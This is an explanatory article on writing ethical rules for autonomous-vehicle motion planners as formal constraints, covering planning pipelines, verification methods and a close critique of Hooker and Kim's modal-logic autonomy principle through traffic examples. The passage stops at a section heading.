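# Formal specification of ethical constraints for autonomous vehicle motion planning

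## What a motion planner decides and what an ethical constraint adds

An ethical constraint for an automated vehicle is a rule about how the vehicle may treat other road users, written precisely enough that a computer can test a planned movement against it. "Keep at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist while passing" is almost precise enough, though a programmer would still have to decide when passing begins and which point on the car to measure from. "Drive considerately near cyclists" is too vague to test. Researchers draw on robotics and moral philosophy, and write the rules in languages borrowed from formal logic. Candidate rules range from safe following distances to the joint autonomy principle, which forbids an agent from adopting a plan that conflicts with a mutually compatible set of other agents' ethical plans. The vehicle whose movement is being judged is called the ego vehicle, and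 the software that plans its movement is its motion planner.

### From sensors to steering

Driving software usually runs as a chain of modules. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into objects with positions. Tracking follows each object over time, and prediction estimates where it will go next. Planning then chooses the ego vehicle's movement, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) describes a car built for Level 4 automation (no human fallback) that issues control commands ten times a second. The planner runs at the same rate, while image-based perception usually runs several times faster because the tracker needs a sequence of readings to follow an object.

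*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) separates route planning, which finds a path across the road network, from behaviour planning, which picks a manoeuvre such as following, yielding or changing lane. Trajectory planning then calculates the short-term movement that carries out the manoeuvre. A trajectory is a planned path with a time attached to every position on it. Two trajectories can follow the same curve around a cyclist with different timing, so that one meets an oncoming van halfway and the other does not. Once the controller has a trajectory, it keeps correcting the difference between the actual and desired speed and steering angle, as *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) explains, but it does not reconsider where the car should go.

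*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes a case put to 18 specialists on automated driving. A passenger is riding to an important meeting in an automated car. Ahead, a cyclist is travelling at half the car's speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The planner receives the map with its lane markings, the positions and speeds of the car and the cyclist, and a prediction of the cyclist's path over the next few seconds. The meeting enters the calculation, if at all, only as a weight on delay. The planner then outputs a trajectory that either stays behind the cyclist or swings out to pass and returns to the lane.

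Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and the cyclist at 5. The car needs four seconds to get from 10 metres behind the cyclist to 10 metres in front. In that time it travels 40 metres, and a planner running ten times a second computes 40 trajectories. An oncoming car at the same speed also travels 40 metres, so the pass needs at least 80 metres of clear road. For every minute the car stays behind the cyclist, the passenger arrives half a minute later.

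Most of those 40 trajectories will hardly differ from one another. FrenetiX, a research planner, recomputes its trajectory at every control cycle even when it doesn't need a different one, so the testing tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts a replanning only when the summed distance between successive trajectories exceeds a threshold. But the planner may abandon the pass in any of the 40, for example because a van has come round the bend. A check of every plan therefore has to finish in less than a tenth of a second, because the planner has other work to do in the same cycle.

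Some systems produce no trajectory to check. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Teng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the pipeline just described from end-to-end planning, in which a learned model works from sensor data towards driving commands without the separate stages. Designers can still impose rules on a learned planner if it outputs a trajectory, even a rough one.

### The planning problem

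Engineers commonly state the trajectory planner's task as "minimise a cost subject to constraints". Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Lab2Car*, used a version of it on self-driving cars in Las Vegas. With the notation slightly simplified, it reads:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + \ell_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad C(x_k)\le 0,\quad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max},\quad x_0=\text{the current state}$$

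The state $x_k$ is the list of numbers that describes the vehicle at time step $k$. In Lab2Car it has six entries: progress along a reference line, sideways distance from that line, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. At each step the planner chooses the inputs $u_k$, which here are the changes in acceleration and steering angle. The function $f$, a simple model of how a car moves, computes the next state from the current state and inputs. Choosing all the inputs therefore fixes the whole trajectory, which in this system extends eight seconds ahead.

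The cost function, made up of $\ell$ for each step and $\ell_f$ for the last one, scores trajectories, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest score. The function might penalize harsh braking or lost time. A hard constraint is a condition every acceptable trajectory must meet, regardless of its score. The inequality $C(x_k)\le 0$ expresses conditions on the state, such as staying on the road.

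The same concern can be expressed as a penalty or as a hard constraint, with different results. Suppose a planner minimises a total penalty, adding one point for each second of delay and one point for each 10 centimetres by which the car comes closer to a cyclist than 1.5 metres. If passing at 1.3 metres saves three seconds, the planner passes, because doing so adds two points and avoids three. If 1.5 metres is a hard constraint, the planner cannot choose that trajectory, regardless of the time saved. With hard constraints, however, there are some situations in which no trajectory meets every condition, so the problem has no solution.

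Heim and colleagues measured how such conditions change a planner's driving. They used Urban Driver, a planner trained to imitate human drivers, and added a second program that turned its rough trajectories into ones a car could follow. They simulated the two together on 1,602 half-minute situations from real drives. When the second program tracked Urban Driver's trajectories and ignored obstacles, the car had 0.057 front collisions per situation and covered 215 metres on average. With a constraint that made the car yield to everything predicted to cross its path, collisions fell to 0.010 and distance fell to 112 metres. A looser constraint, which also let the car go first if its own plan put it ahead, gave 0.008 collisions and 136 metres. Under both constraints, the car also violated acceleration limits more often.

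Heim and colleagues explain that collisions did not reach zero because the constraints depend on predictions of what others will do, which can be wrong. A constraint is hard only with respect to the planner's model of the scene. If the planner predicts that a cyclist will ride straight on and the cyclist swerves around a pothole, a plan that satisfied every constraint can still end in a collision.

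### Limits on action and rankings of outcomes

An ethical constraint adds a condition or a term to this problem for moral reasons, and moral philosophy offers two broad sources for it. Deontological rules limit how an agent may act, even where breaking the rule would produce a better result overall. Consequentialist rules rank the available actions by their outcomes and select the best. When the car is behind the cyclist, a consequentialist calculation would add up expected injuries, delays to the passenger and the traffic behind, and perhaps emissions, and would favour a close pass if that gave a lower total. A deontological rule could forbid the close pass because it endangers the cyclist to save other people time. A common analogy treats deontological rules as hard constraints and consequentialist rules as part of the cost function, but the match is only approximate.

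Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues for the consequentialist approach that engineers use for dams and reactors, which is to multiply how bad each event would be by its probability and compare the totals. In his example, taken from a Google patent, a car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light. The car could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent's illustrative figures give a collision with an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, for a penalty of 1. The car moves over if the information it would gain is worth more than the combined penalties.

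Goodall sees two weaknesses in vehicles that follow rules. First, the rules can conflict and leave the car with no recommended action. It may then stop, which is often unsafe on a fast road. Weighing risks, by contrast, always yields an answer. Second, the rules can ignore how likely each outcome is. Gerdes and Thornton proposed a scheme in 2015 in which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. A car following such a scheme and facing a likely crash with another vehicle might accelerate for a one per cent chance of escape, when braking would have meant a mild, low-speed collision.

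The conflict problem applies to any set of hard constraints. The one-per-cent case is a stronger objection to the wording "avoid collision if at all possible" than to deontological rules in general. A rule can mention probability and still be a limit. For example, "Never expose a cyclist to more than a stated chance of serious injury" forbids some actions outright without ranking any actions.

Goodall also acknowledges problems with adding up expected harm. Another patent describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To keep the total expected harm low, it shifts towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone having asked them. Similarly, if a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, software that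 minimises harm always picks the one with the helmet. Many people would find both results unfair, even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Why ordinary driving raises the question more often

Public discussion has mostly concerned versions of the trolley problem, the philosophers' thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one. In one version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car cannot stop. It must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Goodall thinks such cases are useful for testing whether a proposed rule gives an absurd answer in extreme situations. But they misrepresent driving because they offer two options with certain outcomes, whereas a real car has many options and must act on uncertain information. Most drivers will also never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time to choose.

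A motion planner constantly chooses how fast to go, where to sit in the lane, how much room to give a pedestrian and how long a gap to leave. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that road travel at any reasonable speed carries some risk, even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails, so each of these choices distributes some danger among the people on the road. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich explains that a car moving faster than walking pace can't be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second. Nobody wants all traffic to move at walking pace, so someone has to decide how much faster cars should go.

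Human drivers judge by feel how much clearance to leave, but a manufacturer sets it for every car that runs the software. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy." If a clearance setting raises the chance of hitting a cyclist by one in ten million per pass, no passenger will notice, but a fleet that makes ten million passes a week will hit one more cyclist a week on average.

Experts also disagree about these choices, as they did in the double-yellow-line case. Suryana and colleagues asked their experts what the car would do, and some also said what it should do. Just one, the only participant with a background in the law of automated vehicles, thought it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should cross the line and pass, for reasons including traffic flow and the stress of riding with a car close behind. Experts cited safety for both options, since following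 avoids a risky manoeuvre and passing avoids a disrupted queue of traffic. The 18 participants were not directly asked for these opinions, so the study is weak evidence of how common each view is. It does show that "put safety first" does not settle even a simple overtaking decision among people who work on the problem.

### Specifying a rule and checking it

A formal specification states a requirement in a language with fixed grammar and fixed meaning, so that any given trajectory either satisfies it or does not. For the cyclist it could be

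$$\text{for every time } t:\quad \text{alongside}(t)\;\Rightarrow\; d(t)\ge d_{\min}$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance between car and cyclist, $d_{\min}$ is the required clearance, and "alongside" has a definition in terms of their positions. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey how researchers have rewritten parts of traffic law in this way, often in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Written like this, a rule can serve as a constraint inside the planner. It can also serve as the standard for checking a planner that somebody else built, and there are several ways to do the checking.

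Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of the vehicle satisfies the specification in every case the model allows. No amount of driving could cover all those cases. Manas and colleagues describe work by Rizaldi and others, who wrote several traffic rules in the proof assistant Isabelle and used it to verify some of them, including keeping a safe distance. The guarantee holds only under the stated assumptions, so a valid proof that assumes dry-road braking does not rule out a crash on an icy road.

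Proving that a planner meets a requirement is harder under uncertainty. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the general problem as minimising cost while a safety formula holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the risk the designer will tolerate. They note that nobody can solve this problem exactly in practice, so planners use approximations. In their survey, formal guarantees mostly cover physical hazards, and developers rely on testing for situations that the software misreads or that differ from anything in its training data.

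Simulation runs the actual planner, or a close approximation, through a finite number of traffic situations. One bad run shows that the planner can break the rule, but a thousand good runs support only a statistical claim about similar situations in which other road users behave as the simulator makes them behave. Lab2Car lists starting from a standstill among the problems that are difficult to detect in simulation. In the paper's tests on a private track, Urban Driver repeatedly stopped and then failed to start again, and Heim and colleagues kept it off public roads. Road tests take place in real conditions but are short. A different planner went on to drive among pedestrians and parked cars outside Las Vegas casinos with no safety-related intervention by the safety driver, but it covered only 641 metres in total, far too little to reveal a fault that appears once in a million passes.

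Runtime monitoring checks the specification while the car drives, against the current plan or the latest measurements. It needs to establish only whether the specification holds at that moment, not in all possible traffic, and it can trigger a response. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervising layer, tested in simulation, that prompts the planner to try again when a trajectory does not fit the reasons of the people involved. However, a monitor works from estimates. If the sensors put the cyclist 1.6 metres away and the true distance is 1.4, the monitor misses the breach. It may also detect a breach too late for braking to help.

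All of these methods take the specification as given. A car that passes the cyclist with 1.5 metres of clearance satisfies the formula above whether it is travelling at 30 km/h or 90 km/h, so a proof, a simulation or a monitor would show it to be compliant at either speed.

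## The logical test for compatible action plans

A developer who can write any rule precisely still has to decide which rules to write. The operations researcher John Hooker and the ethicist Tae Wan Kim, both at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to derive rules for machines from the idea of acting for a reason. They stated the theory in the notation of modal logic, which deals with possibility and necessity, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018). They revised it with Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania in a preprint, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), and then in a journal article, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021).

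An action must satisfy three principles. The generalization principle requires that the agent's reasons still hold if everyone acts on them. The utility principle requires that the action do at least as much good as any other permitted action. The autonomy principle, the most relevant to traffic, requires that an agent's plans be compatible with other people's ethical plans.

Hooker and Kim were responding to a medical ethics program that scored duties numerically, giving 2 points for respecting a patient's autonomy and −2 for violating it. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed because this benefits ten thousand other people by one point each. To forbid this, the program would have to score the violation at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough with one beneficiary. Hooker and Kim see no reason for the manager's autonomy to be worth more when more people stand to gain from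 violating it. In their theory, autonomy is a hard constraint, so the number of beneficiaries makes no difference.

### Action plans and their reasons

A hiccup has physical causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups also has physical causes, but the person can give a reason for it as well. For Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, this second kind of explanation is what makes behaviour an action. A decision therefore has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which they call an action plan:

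$$C(a)\Rightarrow_a A(a)$$

Here $a$ is the agent, $C(a)$ is the list of reasons and $A(a)$ is the action. The arrow means that $a$ takes the reasons as sufficient to justify the action. It does not stand for logical implication.

An action plan differs from a wish. If a nursing-home patient refuses her medicine and does not want the staff to know, a robot that tells them goes against her wish but does not stop her from doing anything. Similarly, a cyclist who dislikes being overtaken has only a wish, but one about to move out around a parked van has a plan that a passing car could obstruct.

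The reasons in an action plan must be the most general ones the agent holds. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver with no patient on board who is late for an appointment with his boss and uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. If he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, the boss is not part of his reason. His plan is to use the siren whenever punctuality is important, he would otherwise be late and he can get away with it. Formally, if $C\Rightarrow A$ is an action plan, and $C'$ implies $C$ but $C$ does not imply $C'$, then $C'\Rightarrow A$ is not an action plan.

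Without this requirement, an agent could pass the generalization test by describing the action narrowly. Ambulance drivers are rarely late for their bosses, so they could all use the siren on those occasions without anyone cracking down. Software makes such narrow rules easy to write. In the 2019 essay, a designer writes a separate rule for each pair of locations and each hour of the day, allowing the siren for non-emergency patients. Each rule applies too rarely to change how other drivers react to sirens, but together the rules allow the siren for every patient.

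Generality matters for the autonomy test too. Suppose a designer writes "if no pedestrian intends to cross, drive through the crossing without slowing", but the car cannot detect intentions and drives through regardless. As written, the car's reasons never apply at the same time as a pedestrian's plan to cross. But the condition has no effect on the car's behavior, so it is not one of the car's reasons.

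Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent and do not regard present machines as agents with ethical obligations of their own. The machine may contain only rules that the programmer can ethically put there. In the driving examples of Kim and colleagues, $a$ is the driver of an ordinary car or the designer of an automated car's software. For an automated car, the relevant beliefs are therefore those the designer holds months before the car meets any particular pedestrian.

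Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of if-then rules. Such rules suit a behaviour planner, which chooses among a few manoeuvres, better than a trajectory planner. For a neural network, the rule might be "if this network, trained on these data, indicates the siren, use the siren". The designer would then have to find out what would happen if every ambulance obeyed that network, which Hooker and Kim acknowledge could be difficult.

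### The operators

The formulas use three operators:

- $P(S)$ means that $S$ is physically possible.
- $\Box_a S$ means that $a$ is rationally required to believe $S$, so that denying it would be irrational.
- $\Diamond_a S$ means that $a$ can rationally believe $S$. It is equivalent to $\neg\Box_a\neg S$: rationality does not require $a$ to deny $S$.

Suppose a driver is approaching a blind bend on a quiet road, and let $S$ be the statement that a van is coming. She can rationally believe $S$ and can also rationally believe $\neg S$, so $\Diamond_a S$ and $\Diamond_a\neg S$ are both true, but she is not required to believe either. Once she sees the van, $\Box_a S$ is true and she can no longer rationally believe $\neg S$. $\Diamond_a S$ is therefore false only when the driver's evidence completely rules out $S$.

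Kim and colleagues borrow this notation without defining when a formula is true (a formal semantics) or what follows from it (a deductive system). A computer therefore cannot determine whether $\Diamond_a S$ holds by manipulating symbols, and someone has to judge what it is rational to believe. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) takes the logic further by developing a modal logic for Kant's universal-law test, from which the generalization principle derives, and for the concepts of agency the test requires.

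### The test for two agents and for many

In the 2019 and 2021 versions, $a$'s plan $C(a)\Rightarrow_a A(a)$ is consistent with $b$'s plan $C'(b)\Rightarrow_b A'(b)$ when

$$\Diamond_a P\big(A(a)\wedge A'(b)\big)\;\vee\;\neg\Box_a P\big(C(a)\wedge C'(b)\big)$$

The condition is met in either of two ways. First, $a$ can rationally believe that both actions could take place. Second, $a$ can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together, in which case the actions never come into conflict. Negating the formula shows when $a$ violates $b$'s autonomy:

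$$\Box_a\neg P\big(A(a)\wedge A'(b)\big)\;\wedge\;\Box_a P\big(C(a)\wedge C'(b)\big)$$

In words, $a$ must believe both that the actions exclude each other and that the reasons for them can hold at the same time. Filling in the reasons and actions of a particular case turns the consistency condition into a test proposition, a factual statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical.

Checking other agents one at a time misses some wrongs. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who throws a bomb into a crowd. For each person in the crowd, the thrower can rationally believe that this person will escape, but he cannot rationally believe that all of them will. The joint autonomy principle deals with this by testing a plan against a set of other agents' plans. In Hooker and Kim's 2018 formula, $a$ violates the joint autonomy of agents $a_i$, none of whom is $a$, when they have plans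 $C_i(a_i)\Rightarrow A_i(a_i)$ such that

$$\Box P\Big(C(a)\wedge\bigwedge_i C_i(a_i)\Big)\;\wedge\;\Box\Big(A(a)\hookrightarrow\neg\bigwedge_i A_i(a_i)\Big)$$

The large $\bigwedge$ joins all the reasons, or all the actions, with "and". The hooked arrow means "interferes with". The left half requires $a$ to believe that everyone's reasons can apply together, and the right half requires $a$ to believe that $A(a)$ stops the others from all carrying out their actions.

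In a harmless example, two charging bays are free and drivers $b$ and $c$ are each heading for one. If a third driver $a$ takes a bay, either $b$ or $c$ can still charge, so $a$'s plan is consistent with each of theirs separately. But $b$ and $c$ can no longer both charge, as they could have without $a$, so $a$'s plan fails the joint test.

A footnote in the 2021 article adds a condition not stated in the 2018 formula, that the others' plans must be compatible with one another. The symmetric version of the test needs this condition. If $b$ and $c$ were both heading for the same bay, their actions could not both succeed, whatever $a$ did. Without the condition, even someone parking a mile away would have a plan jointly inconsistent with theirs.

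### The argument from universality

Kim and colleagues base the principle on what they call the universality of reason, which holds that if certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Suppose a driver blocks a cyclist's way because he is in a hurry. The cyclist could conceivably have the same reason to block him. The driver must accept that this reason would justify her action as well, so he endorses having his own plan obstructed. They consider this a contradiction because he is deciding both to do something and not to do it.

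The argument's weak step is the inference from "she would be justified in stopping me" to "I have decided that I should be stopped". A tennis player who plans to win can accept that her opponent has equally good reason to prevent it without deciding to lose. If the argument worked, it would rule out ordinary competition as well as assault, because it does not depend on how serious the interference is.

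Hooker and Kim gave a different argument in 2018. An agent who chooses a rule legislates for everyone. A set of rules for everyone is rational only if no rule in it interferes with another, and adopting an interfering plan makes the set incompatible. This argument supports the joint version directly, since three plans can be incompatible even when every pair is compatible. The first argument fits the bomb case less well, because no particular person is certain to have their plan blocked.

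But when two plans conflict, either agent can make the set compatible again by giving way. Under the argument, the agent who "introduces" the conflict is at fault, which suggests that whoever adopted a plan last should yield. For vehicles that replan ten times a second, the order of adoption could reverse several times during one approach to a junction. Both arguments are sketches, and the 2021 article refers readers elsewhere for a full defence of its principles.

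### The rescue at the bus stop

The authors' main illustration concerns a pedestrian, $b$, who plans to cross the street to catch a bus provided no cars are coming. She starts to cross without noticing a car, and $a$ pulls her back. Let $W$ mean that $b$ wants to catch a bus, $S$ that there is a stop across the street, $T$ that cars are approaching her and $X$ that she is about to cross. The plans are

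$$(W\wedge S\wedge\neg T)\Rightarrow_b \text{cross}\qquad\qquad (T\wedge X)\Rightarrow_a \text{hold}$$

and the test proposition is

$$\Diamond_a P(\text{cross}\wedge\text{hold})\;\vee\;\neg\Box_a P(W\wedge S\wedge\neg T\wedge T\wedge X)$$

The left half is false, since $b$ cannot cross while $a$ is preventing her from crossing. The right half contains both $\neg T$ and $T$. Cars cannot be both approaching and not approaching, so the reasons cannot all hold together. The right half is therefore true, and the rescue passes the test. The rescue involves force, but it does not conflict with the pedestrian's plan, which never included crossing in front of a car.

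In the 2018 version of the case where no car is coming and $a$ holds her back anyway, $a$'s reasons include $\neg T$, as hers do. The contradiction therefore disappears, both halves of the test are false, and $a$ violates her autonomy.

The first verdict depends on how $b$'s plan is worded. If her condition is "I see no cars", it can be true while a car is approaching. Both sets of reasons can then hold at the same time, and pulling her back becomes a violation. The generality requirement may help, because she presumably cares whether cars are coming and looks in order to find out. A pedestrian who really does plan to cross regardless of traffic is a harder case. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who plans to leave the nursing home while disoriented, perhaps with a coherent reason for taking the risk. In their view, a robot's report that leads staff to confine her violates her autonomy unless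 she has agreed to the policy.

### The pedestrian and the car behind

In the second example, a pedestrian $b$ dashes in front of $a$'s fast-moving car while another driver, $c$, follows closely. Braking hard may cause a rear-end crash. Let $D$ mean that $b$ is dashing out and $F$ that $c$ is following closely. The driver can choose between two plans:

$$(D\wedge F)\Rightarrow_a \text{brake}\qquad\qquad (D\wedge F)\Rightarrow_a \neg\text{brake}$$

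The pedestrian has many plans that require her to stay alive and uninjured, such as going to work tomorrow. Let $C_b\Rightarrow_b A_b$ be one of them. The following driver also has such plans, including $C_c\Rightarrow_c A_c$.

Kim and colleagues first test braking against the follower's plan:

$$\Diamond_a P(\text{brake}\wedge A_c)\;\vee\;\neg\Box_a P(D\wedge F\wedge C_c)$$

The left half is true. The driver can rationally believe that he might brake without a rear-end collision, even if that is improbable. Braking therefore passes, and the right half no longer matters. They then test not braking against the pedestrian's plan:

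$$\Diamond_a P(\neg\text{brake}\wedge A_b)\;\vee\;\neg\Box_a P(D\wedge F\wedge C_b)$$

The left half is false because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape death or serious injury if he does not brake. The right half is also false because the pedestrian's reasons for going to work tomorrow can hold while she is in front of a car with another close behind it. Not braking violates her autonomy, so the driver must brake. Kim and colleagues comment in the preprint that the truth of these propositions depends on physics, and that polling drivers would add little.

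The calculation needs a correction to the formula. The expression $P(\neg\text{brake}\wedge A_b)$ does not mention that the pedestrian is in front of the car. Taken literally, it asks whether it is physically possible for $a$ not to brake and for $b$ to go to work tomorrow, and of course it is, on any day when she stays on the pavement. To get the intended answer, the circumstances have to go inside the brackets:

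$$\Diamond_a P\big(D\wedge F\wedge C_b\wedge\neg\text{brake}\wedge A_b\big)$$

Kim and colleagues evidently have this in mind, and their formula for the generalization principle does include the agent's reasons alongside the action.

Even when corrected, the test does not account for how likely each outcome is. Braking would pass even if the follower had a 90 per cent chance of serious injury, because escape would still be possible. If the pedestrian had a small chance of jumping clear, not braking would also pass, and the autonomy principle would no longer favour either action. The example gives a definite answer because one harm is assumed to be certain and the other is not. It also offers only two actions, whereas a real car could brake less hard or steer. Numerical versions of the case have to account for both probabilities and these additional actions.

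The answer is less secure if the agent is a designer. A driver who brakes once can rationally believe that the car behind will stop in time, but a designer whose rule will apply in ten thousand such emergencies cannot rationally believe that every follower will escape injury. Because the followers' plans are compatible with one another, the braking rule resembles the bomb under the joint test, in that someone is certain to be injured even though no particular person is. A rule of not braking also fails because it injures pedestrians, so the designer has no permitted rule. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2021 article discusses this problem. Judging each emergency separately would still forbid the bomb, but the designer would have to reason as if they were a driver in a single emergency.

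### Consent and unethical plans

Interference does not violate autonomy if the person has given informed consent to it. Hooker and Kim treat consent as a change to the person's plan. If $b$ has agreed that others may stop her from doing $A'(b)$ in circumstances $K$, her plan becomes

$$\neg K\wedge C'(b)\Rightarrow_b A'(b)$$

Anyone who stops her on the grounds that $K$ applies has $K$ among their reasons. Their reasons contradict hers, as in the rescue at the bus stop, and the test is met.

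Hooker and Kim apply the test to a care institution where patients lose certain privileges if they refuse medicine. The machine's rule is "if the patient has consented to notification and has not taken the medicine, inform the supervisor". One patient plans to use the privileges if she has refused medicine and has not consented to notification. The rule and her plan do not conflict, because the rule applies only if she has consented and her plan applies only if she has not. If the designer removes the consent condition from the rule, both can apply at once, and the rule violates the autonomy of any patient with that plan.

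Consent counts only if the person understands what may follow and has realistic alternatives to agreeing. These conditions are hard to meet on a public road. A passenger may accept terms that describe how the car drives, but a cyclist outside the car has not, and someone who has to cross a main road to reach work has little choice about being there.

Unethical plans are the other exemption. According to Kim and colleagues, such a plan lacks a coherent set of reasons and so is not strictly an action plan. A robot may therefore grab the arm of someone stealing a phone. But the interference must prevent only unethical behaviour. As Hooker and Kim point out, a robot that locks its owner in a closet to stop him from falsifying a tax return also prevents many innocent actions and so violates his autonomy.

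This restriction also explains why the braking case relies on the pedestrian's other plans. Her plan to run into traffic may be unethical, so a driver who only frustrated that plan might not wrong her. But a driver who hits her also ends all her other plans, including those for work.

The second exemption makes the definition refer to itself. Whether $a$ may block $b$'s plan depends on whether $b$'s plan is ethical, which depends on whether it interferes with some other ethical plan, possibly $a$'s own. Kim and colleagues say that the definition continues "recursively". For pairs of plans, one natural way to write it is:

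$$E(p)\iff G(p)\wedge U(p)\wedge\neg\exists q\,\big(E(q)\wedge p\text{ interferes with }q\big)$$

$E$ means that a plan is ethical, $G$ that it satisfies the generalization principle, and $U$ that it satisfies the utility principle. The test permits self-defence if the attacker's plan fails $G$, because that plan is unethical and the defender may block it. A bystander who holds the defender back in that case acts wrongly, because this interferes with an ethical plan.

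Suppose two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, both planning to cross at once. If both plans satisfy $G$ and $U$ and each interferes with the other, then the first is ethical exactly when the second is not. The definition allows either plan to be the ethical one and gives no way to choose between them. If three plans interfere in a ring, the first with the second, the second with the third and the third with the first, there is no consistent way to label them ethical or unethical. If the first is ethical, then the third is unethical and the second is therefore ethical, but then the first interferes with an ethical plan.

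The definition of the utility principle is also circular. In the 2021 article, the principle compares an action only with alternatives that respect autonomy, so $U$ depends on the autonomy test, which itself depends on $U$. A programmer would have to decide in what order to evaluate the principles and what to do when the definition has several solutions or none.

### Which agent has to yield

In Hooker and Kim's 2018 account, interference has a direction. They count pulling a pedestrian back as interference with her plan to cross the street, but not the reverse, although the two actions exclude each other. The hooked arrow therefore runs only from pulling to crossing. They assume that the concept of interference is clear enough for practical purposes and do not analyse it further. Interference generally involves coercion, disabling injury, suppression of a person's rational faculties, or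 death.

A causal account might explain the direction in this example, since the pull makes the crossing fail. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) uses causal models of agency to represent means and ends, though for a different Kantian principle. But on the one-lane bridge either car would block the other, so causation does not single one out. When a car changes lane into a short gap, people say it interferes with the car behind, which has to brake. The car behind could equally prevent the lane change by keeping its speed. People say the lane-changer interferes because they already think a vehicle in its lane has priority.

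The later test avoids the undefined arrow by requiring only that both actions be possible together. It therefore treats the two drivers on the bridge alike. Each must believe that they cannot both cross at once and that their reasons can both apply, so each violates the other's autonomy. The same happens with the charging bays, where $b$'s plan conflicts with those of $a$ and $c$ taken together, and $c$'s with those of $a$ and $b$ taken together. The test identifies the conflict but does not determine who must wait, and if $a$, $b$ and $c$ all respond by giving up their plans, the bays stay empty.

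The only remaining asymmetry is in the subscript on the operators, which refers to one agent's beliefs. Suppose $a$ can see that $b$ has started across the bridge, but $b$ has not looked. Then $a$ violates $b$'s autonomy, while $b$, who can still believe that the bridge is clear, may not violate $a$'s. Careless drivers would gain priority over careful ones unless rational belief includes a duty to look, which the papers do not state explicitly.

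### The last slice of brie

In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, the philosopher Fritz McDonald (2022) objects that the autonomy principle forbids too much. In the example, two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, and one reaches the table first and takes it. Their plans are incompatible, but neither guest does anything wrong. McDonald's other objections include doubts that machines can judge what it is rational to believe.

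He slightly misreads the second half of the formula, taking it to be satisfied when the two agents have different reasons, whereas it requires that the reasons cannot both hold at once. His objection still holds with the correct reading. Both guests can want the brie at the same time and only one can have it, so if each plan is simply "if I want the brie, I will take it", both plans fail the test. Hooker and Kim could cite the 2018 paper to reply that taking cheese is neither coercion nor injury and so is not interference, but the later formula contains no such limit.

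A better reply is that the guests' plans are conditional. Each guest intends to take the slice if it is still there when they reach the table. When the second guest finds the plate empty, her condition is false, so her plan does not require her to take anything. Much of driving works this way. A driver plans to enter a gap if it is still open, or to use a charging bay if it is still free.

The published formula also rejects these plans. Suppose the first guest arrives at time $t_1$ and the second at $t_2$. The slice could physically be there at both times, because the first guest might leave it. The reasons can therefore hold together but the two actions cannot, so the plans fail the test. To pass the conditional plans, the formula would have to test whether both sets of reasons can hold *when each agent acts on its plan*. If the first guest finds the slice, he takes it, so the second guest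 cannot find it there and no conflict arises.

This repair creates a new problem, because people could now defeat any plan by making its condition false. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross if the crossing is clear. A driver who parks on the crossing all afternoon would not count as interfering with her. Worse, if people described every plan as conditional on nobody obstructing it ("I will walk home unless a car hits me"), even running over a pedestrian would be compatible with her plans.

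So it matters which conditions a person has actually accepted. A party guest accepts that someone else may get to the cheese first, which comes close to consenting to that kind of interference. A driver looking for a charging bay similarly accepts that another driver may take it first, but a pedestrian does not accept that a car may hit her. Conditional plans answer McDonald's objection where people share such an understanding, but physical facts alone cannot establish that they do.

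Timing causes another problem. If two cars reach the same gap at the same moment, the condition "still free" is true for both, and they will collide unless at least one plan contains an extra condition, such as "and no car is coming from my right".

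## Turning the test into a calculation about trajectories

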